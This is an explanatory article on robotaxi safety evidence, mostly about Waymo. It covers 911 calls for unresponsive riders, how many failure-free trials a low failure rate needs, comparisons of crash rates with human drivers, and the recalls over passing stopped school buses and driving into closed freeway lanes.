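Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. The count comes from Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service. City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists him among the officials scheduled to brief two council committees. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. That would be about three of the 99. Austin officials said San Francisco had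 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco has not released its own figure, and the companies don't publish any.

The calls are rare compared with the number of rides. Waymo reports 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin through December 2025, roughly the period of the 99 calls. In California, its cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride in the third quarter of 2026, including empty miles. If the ratio was similar in Austin, there were about 1.3 million rides there, and one call per 13,000 rides. Fewer than 0.01% of rides would then have led to a needless call. Even with so few false alarms, about 97% of the calls did not lead to a hospital trip, because riders who need a hospital are even rarer. At the same rate, September's rides in California would have produced about 115 calls.

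"False alarm" is a slightly unfair term because the assistant correctly observed that the passenger was not responding, and some passengers may have needed help without needing a hospital. The same procedure also catches real emergencies. In December 2025, a passenger was giving birth on the way to a San Francisco hospital when the car detected "unusual activity", and the assistant who checked on her called the emergency services.

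The expected-loss rule for the door also applies to these calls. If 3% of unresponsive riders need a hospital, calling is worthwhile when failing to call for a rider who needs one does more than about 32 times as much harm as a needless call. Failing to call for a heart attack almost certainly does. But the company decides whether to call, while the city pays for the ambulance and other patients may wait longer for one. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the reporters that this weakens the company's incentive to solve the problem.

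Patterson told the council that his service did not want to commit so many resources to calls that usually need no further treatment. That is reasonable at a 3% rate, but sending fewer people to every call would also leave fewer for the three patients in 99 who need them. A better approach is to find out more before calling. A taxi driver can shake the passenger's shoulder, and a robotaxi might use a camera or another sensor to check for breathing.

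Suppose, using invented rates, that such a check clears 90% of healthy sleepers but also 1% of people who need a hospital. Out of 1,000 unresponsive riders, 30 of whom need a hospital, the number of calls would fall from 1,000 to about 127, and nearly a quarter of them would be for real emergencies. The check would clear one person who needs a hospital for about every 3,300 unresponsive riders. With 250 incidents a year, as in San Francisco, this would happen about once in 13 years, and with 100 times as many rides, about seven times a year.

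### How much testing a low rate needs

A company that claims its cars fail less than once in a million exits needs evidence. The simplest is a long run of exits without a failure.

Suppose the car fails with probability *p* at each exit, independently of the others. The probability of *n* exits without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives about 3/*p* when *p* is small. So after *n* exits without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million failure-free exits. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, which is different from a 95% chance that the system is safe.

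If the test produces one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. With two failures, it would need 6.3 million.

At September's rate, Waymo's cars in California complete 3 million exits in about two months. But if a cyclist is close at 1% of exits, only 30,000 of them test whether the car detects cyclists. Even if the car detected every cyclist, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1 in 10,000. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would take 300 million exits, or about 16 years at that rate. Someone would also have to confirm that the car had missed nobody, which is hard because most missed cyclists ride past without a collision or a complaint.

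The best-known calculation of this kind is in a RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes the result as 275 million miles without a death, for 95% confidence. This is the same rule, with miles as the trials, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years.

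The website Driverless Future objected that RAND had counted deaths instead of fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so counting deaths overstates how often human drivers have fatal crashes. Correcting this lowers the human rate, and by the site's figures a self-driving system would need about 9% more miles to show that it matches the lower rate. The site also calculates that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence, but a system no safer than a human driver would pass that test half the time.

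It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are better than human drivers, particularly if the difference is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (the driving technology company Mobileye). The paper criticises these estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. With one crash, for example, the normal approximation gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about 2.6/*n*, while the exact calculation gives 4.7/*n*. RAND's figure of 275 million miles avoids this problem because it is based on the binomial distribution, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

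Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and its cars covered another 33.3 million in California alone over the next three months. That is more than the 275 million miles RAND's test requires, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016, but the test also requires that none of those miles involve a death. Waymo's crash record allows a more useful comparison with human drivers, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

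### New software and linked failures

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, but Waymo's miles come from several generations of hardware and many versions of its software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that past miles are certain to be relevant only if nothing has changed.

Suppose a car completes 2.9 million exits, then another 100,000 after a software update, all without a failure. Together, the 3 million exits suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000. But if the update introduced a fault that affects 1 exit in 50,000, there is about a one in seven chance that it would not have appeared yet. The 100,000 exits since the update support only an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000. Discarding all the earlier evidence would usually be too strict, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. The company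 would need to show which parts an update can affect and test those again.

Earlier evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The mailing-list post argues that nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so the miles driven should add to existing confidence rather than be the only evidence of safety. Suppose that simulations and design reviews justify a 90% belief that a door system fails once in 10 million exits and a 10% belief that it fails once in 100,000. After 300,000 exits without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. This result depends on the starting belief, and 90% confidence would not be justified if the simulations had omitted unlit bicycles.

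Trials also have to be independent, and door openings often are not, because many happen at the same kerbs, in the same weather and with the same blind spots. If 3 million exits came in groups of 50, and the car got either all or none of each group right, they would amount to only 60,000 independent trials. The upper bound would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 20,000. Real exits are less closely linked, but even a correlation of 0.1 within each group would raise the bound to about 1 in 170,000.

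Adding cars provides almost no extra evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet. The Wuhan stoppage disabled about 100 cars in one evening. The day before, each of those cars could have added dozens of successful rides to the record without making a shared fault any less likely. If an outage can happen on any day, two months without one amount to about 60 trials, however many rides the fleet completes. The upper bound on the outage rate is then one every 20 days.

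## What crash records show on average

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles that their rate of injury crashes can be compared with that of human drivers. Each rate is just crashes divided by miles, but it is hard to make sure that both rates count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

### Making the two rates comparable

In the United States, crash data for driverless cars come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which driving automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, companies had to report crashes that caused any damage at all. In 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Data on human drivers come mainly from police reports, which miss about a third of injury crashes and an even larger share of minor ones.

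The order changed in June 2025. If nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less, a company now has to report the crash only if it involved a single vehicle or if the company's car struck something. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that no data on human drivers' crashes follow this rule, so the company stopped making comparisons that include crashes of every severity. It still compares crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault.

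Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, so 100 reported crashes count as about 147. It doesn't adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or in which an airbag deploys, although some of those probably go unreported too.

The rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

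Crash rates also depend on location. Waymo takes its human benchmark from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are mostly dense areas with many crashes. With data up to July 2024, this weighting raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

The human injury benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes and weighted by location. Both adjustments are reasonable and both favour Waymo, but most of Waymo's advantage would remain without them. With them, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to 74%. Removing the location weighting too leaves a reduction of about 66%, assuming the weighting still adds 29% to the human rate.

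### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows the approximate number of crashes expected from average human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
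| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the top row are calculated from two figures that Waymo published. It reported 94.82% fewer of these crashes than expected, a difference of 55. The expected number is 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, which leaves 3 observed crashes. The city figures imply that one happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

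A count of three is small enough that chance could easily have made it two or five. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, which is reasonable for chance error because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The interval doesn't cover mistakes in matching roads or reporting.

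The number of serious crashes has also been stable. Waymo's figures through December 2025 showed 92% fewer serious crashes, or 35 fewer, which again implies that three occurred. By March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94%. The percentage improved because the cars drove further without another serious crash. However, Waymo counts a serious injury only after obtaining a police report that confirms it, so late reports could still raise the total, and three more crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

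The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has much less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

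Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

### The insurance institute's study

Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), instead removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or involved no actual crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand.

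The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 of these incidents while driving about 50 million miles without a human driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents were too minor to count. They excluded 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample. If they had counted all 372, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. But only a large error could have hidden a disadvantage. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so its true rate would reach the human rate only if 139 of the 308 exclusions were mistakes.

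They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. These signs appeared in 68% of the incidents marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". If 16% of the 308 dismissed incidents belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human rate. If only the 25 clear cases were counted, it would be 88% below.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Reportable crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
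|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The interval for a count of two runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own figures its injury crash rate there is 84% below the benchmark.

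The overall human rate weights each city by how much people drive there, so Los Angeles counts for 41%, although only a tenth of Waymo's miles were there. This hardly affects the result, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Why the results differ

The IIHS figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mostly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. This estimate is based on only 14 crashes, and the severity of seven others was unknown. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both groups, the reduction is about 75%.

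The results for San Francisco are further apart, with a reduction of 35% for all reportable crashes in the IIHS study and 90% for injury crashes in Waymo's data. One reason is that, according to Waymo's release notes, California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the IIHS data for San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, though part of this difference comes from Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting ($300 instead of $1,000). For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco.

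The benchmarks also cover different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars operate. Waymo's Bay Area benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would close about 40% of that gap, and the choice of streets probably explains much of the rest. Waymo's own cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, counting any injury that somebody alleges. This rate is 47% below the IIHS figure for human drivers, even though the IIHS figure is not corrected for unreported crashes.

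The choice of benchmark affects the results for cyclists even more. IIHS found three reportable crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes with injured cyclists, with an interval of roughly 74% to 94% based on nine crashes.

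But Waymo estimates that human drivers would have about 0.24 such crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05 for all police-reported bicycle crashes. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's nine crashes would be only about a third fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better one here, because cyclists are concentrated in the dense districts where robotaxis operate. Even so, the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for cyclists is weaker than one would think from the 86% figure.

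### Companies without a published rate

These rates apply only to Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and federal rules don't require it. The IIHS researchers identified 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. The researchers recommend that companies report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

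Researchers can compare types of crashes even without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash reports of all US operators and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports. Crashes involving a single vehicle, or a vehicle turning across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

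The ratio is similar without Waymo, the dominant operator, at 14 to 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45. Other companies' cars may share this strength. Their crash rates could still be higher than Waymo's or human drivers', because the mix of crashes doesn't indicate how often they happen.

Jang also found that Waymo and Cruise reported driverless cars differently in the federal data. Waymo lists no operator, whereas Cruise listed a remote one. Anyone who selects only the reports with no operator will get a sample that is 99.8% Waymo and may mistake it for the whole industry.

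### Company data, average drivers and freeways

Waymo's figures are open to the objection that the company itself chose the method, counted the miles and wrote the crash reports. However, the method has been peer reviewed, the crash reports are public, and failing to report a crash would break federal rules. IIHS also reached a similar result for injuries using a different benchmark. Two of its three researchers had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff and others, but they judged each crash themselves.

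IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, but Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to the human benchmark. The written accounts of crashes are a greater concern. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but Jang, using a language model, identified this from the company's account in only seven. Human readers may do better, but claims about who hit whom deserve more caution than counts of injuries.

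Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, so the comparison measures what happens when its cars replace ordinary driving. That doesn't settle whether beating the average is enough. A stricter benchmark would need the number of miles driven by sober, attentive people, which nobody records. Professional drivers would be the most useful comparison for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, but Waymo knows of no public data that would allow it.

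Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Because the two figures are so close, modern safety equipment explains little of the difference in claims between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones.

Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang examined the more severe driverless crashes and found that 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. That 42% concerns how often a crash causes an injury, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 82%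 reduction in injury crashes per mile. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deployed an airbag also fell by 82%. Empty cars also can't explain the reduction in injuries to pedestrians.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which is a gap because 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS cities happened there. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, who note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

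Recent events show why safety results from city streets may not apply to freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's recall report (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. A later version of the report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), states that all cars capable of driverless operation had received corrected software by 29 June. Injury rates on city streets could not have revealed this fault, and a passenger let out in such a lane would be in far more danger than on a quiet street.

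### What the records leave out about passengers

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo while it was "in transport", meaning not parked in a valid space. Waymo adopted these conditions to match police data, which leave out vehicles that were not touched and treat parked cars as fixed objects. The conditions make the comparison fairer, but they also exclude much of the harm that a bad decision about a passenger could cause.

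Whether a door strike counts depends on whether the car was validly parked. Waymo regards a car as validly parked if it is in park and either in a marked space or within 18 inches (46 centimetres) of the kerb. In its release notes, Waymo applies this rule to the 2025 crash on Seventh Street in San Francisco, in which a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path. It lists two of its cars for that crash and classifies one, without identifying which, as validly parked and therefore not in transport. So drop-offs may not always count, even though Waymo describes validly parked cars as waiting for future customers.

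| What happens | Does it count in Waymo's injury comparison? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist hits the door of a Waymo stopped in a traffic lane and is hurt | Yes |
| A cyclist hits the door of a Waymo in a valid space at the kerb and is hurt | Apparently not |
| A cyclist swerves around the door, and another vehicle hits them | No, if nothing touches the Waymo |
| A passenger gets out in traffic, and another vehicle hits her | No, if nothing touches the Waymo |
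| A passenger is stuck in the car or under threat from somebody outside | No, unless an injury crash follows |

Some of the excluded crashes still appear in the federal records, because companies have had to report crashes to which their cars allegedly contributed, even without contact. Waymo's downloadable list also shows which reported crashes it treats as in transport, so researchers could look up each known door strike. Other door strikes would be harder to find, because the list has categories for cyclists, pedestrians and several kinds of vehicle collision, but none for doors. A door strike included in the count would normally appear as an ordinary cyclist crash.

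The human benchmark should leave out doors opened from parked cars for the same reason, so the exclusion does not necessarily favour Waymo. But we can learn almost nothing about doors opened at the kerb from the 86% reduction for cyclists. If, hypothetically, passengers getting out of validly parked Waymos had injured nine more cyclists, the true number of injured cyclists would double, but the published reduction would still be 86%.

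Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure here, as for other door errors. A record designed for passengers would count door openings, alerts, holds and overrides, and measure how long people waited when they could not safely leave, but Waymo's safety data include none of these.

Crash records can miss events such as the 99 emergency calls in Austin about unresponsive Waymo riders. Those calls amount to about nine per million driverless miles, roughly 18 times Waymo's injury crash rate in the city (0.52 per million miles).

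## Failures concentrated in particular situations

Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, averaged over hundreds of millions of miles. The cars could still handle a particular situation badly nearly every time. Average reliability is the share of all occasions on which a system acts correctly, while worst-case reliability is that share within the kinds of situation where the system does worst.

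Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi makes a dangerous error at 1 in 100,000 ordinary stops, but at half the stops of one rare kind, such as those beside a bike lane that runs between the car and the kerb. If 1 stop in 10,000 is of the rare kind, then a million stops include 999,900 ordinary ones, which produce about 10 errors, and 100 rare ones, which produce about 50. The car avoids dangerous errors at about 99.994% of stops, yet about 50 of its 60 errors happen at the rare kind.

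### Measuring the average and the tail

To calculate these measures, engineers sort the stops into groups. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of stops in group *i* and *f*ᵢ the failure rate in that group.

- The overall failure rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. In the example, this is 0.9999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.5, or about 0.006%.
- The worst-group rate is the largest *f*ᵢ, which is 50%.
- The mean of the worst tail is the failure rate over the riskiest share α of all stops. It equals (Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)/α, where *v*ᵢ is the part of group *i* that falls in the tail, so the *v*ᵢ add up to α. Banks apply the same measure to financial losses and call it expected shortfall.

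| Riskiest share of stops (α) | Mean failure rate in that share |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0.006% |

The overall rate can be low even when the car serves a small group badly, while the worst-group rate doesn't depend on how small that group is. The tail mean is a compromise between the two, but it requires choosing a value for α.

The measures can rank two cars differently. A car that fails at 1 in 10,000 stops of every kind has 100 failures per million stops, compared with 60 for the car in the example. It is worse on average, but its failure rate at the rare stops is 5,000 times lower.

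The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of stops. If the company expands to a city where 1 stop in 1,000 is the rare kind, the same software fails 510 times per million stops there, 8.5 times as often as before. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no programmed response to as the company expands to 15 US cities.

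Finding such a weakness through ordinary driving takes a long time. A car with this flaw has about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 randomly chosen stops without a failure, and a 3% chance of completing five staged stops of the rare kind without one. Five staged stops are therefore slightly more likely to reveal the flaw than 50,000 random ones, but they can be staged only if someone has thought of the situation.

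### Why the situations must be specified

Reliability in the worst conceivable situation could not be used to tell a good car from a bad one, because every car fails in some conceivable situation and would score zero. For example, an unlit cyclist in dark clothes could come round a parked lorry in thick fog half a second before the door opens.

Dividing real stops too finely causes a similar problem. If every stop counts as its own situation, any situation with a failure has a 100% failure rate. Groups of moderate size can also mislead. Suppose a car fails at 1% of stops everywhere, and an analyst divides 2,000 stops into 100 groups of 20. There is an 82% chance that at least one group contains two or more failures and so appears to have a failure rate of 10% or higher. Analysts therefore need to define the groups before they look at the results, and collect enough stops in each.

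The operational design domain sets the outer limit on the situations a self-driving car is meant to handle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including limits on place, environment and time of day. A company can exclude a situation by keeping its cars out of it. For each remaining situation, the company needs to know how often its cars encounter it and how often they fail. In this letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

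### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video in September 2025 of a Waymo driving around such a bus. According to NHTSA's letter, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it, close to students who were getting off. It then turned left around the bus and passed the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

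Austin's school district found many more cases. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 documented incidents. The district had asked Waymo not to operate when buses usually pick up and drop off students. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six incidents. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, had documented none, according to Education Week (2026).

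In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, Waymo explained that its cars had detected the buses. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that was stopping for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

This feature was not new, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software more often incorrectly determined that the car was blocking a bus. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

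Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to correct it before the next regular release, and Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

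Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. The remedy was software that the 3,067 recalled robotaxis had already received, although Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) writes that the recall took them off the road. Waymo believed the software had "meaningfully improved" the cars' performance, according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025).

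### Incidents after the correction

The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). The board investigates accidents but does not regulate car makers.

At least one later incident involved remote staff. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped behind a school bus in Austin, got help from a remote operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator told the car it could go, then a person overruled software that had correctly stopped, and the November correction could not have prevented that. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December what criteria its remote staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

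On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars, to examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that happened after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating the cars. The agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

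The incident counts differ because they measure different things. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to one software fault. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district.

Even if most incidents came after the correction, it may have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the update and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to about 0.9. Austin's own count rose only from 19 in late November to 20 in early January, which suggests a similar fall at first, though schools were closed for part of that time.

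But the cars kept passing buses for months after the update, so either it did not remove the fault in every case or the incidents had other causes, such as mistakes by remote staff. Waymo's point about citations is encouraging but limited, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it.

Waymo's cars might still illegally pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. Education Week mentions security videos of human drivers passing the same buses, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison requires dividing each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Waymo's number of encounters isn't public, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can make that comparison.

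### Closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The table combines the events in two recalls but is incomplete, because Waymo's report on the first also mentions "other events" without listing them.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area |
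| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Includes, apparently, 3 on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 9 November | 3 | Not stated |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to NHTSA's recall report. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize planned closures. In May, cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones, and Waymo suspended freeway driving again.

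Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it while an officer shouted for it to stop. The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential area. Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives. A door override would not have helped them, because they were moving at speed among construction workers and equipment.

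Waymo first reported the recall on 12 June, according to NHTSA (2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closed lane. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

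The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

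On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It became public on 17 November, and Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

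Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, both apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, which it called "largely isolated". The other concerns police who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had corrected that fault by 6 November.

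The closed-lane fault still had no permanent remedy on 30 November. Rivers reported that day that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Before the cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not announced a timetable.

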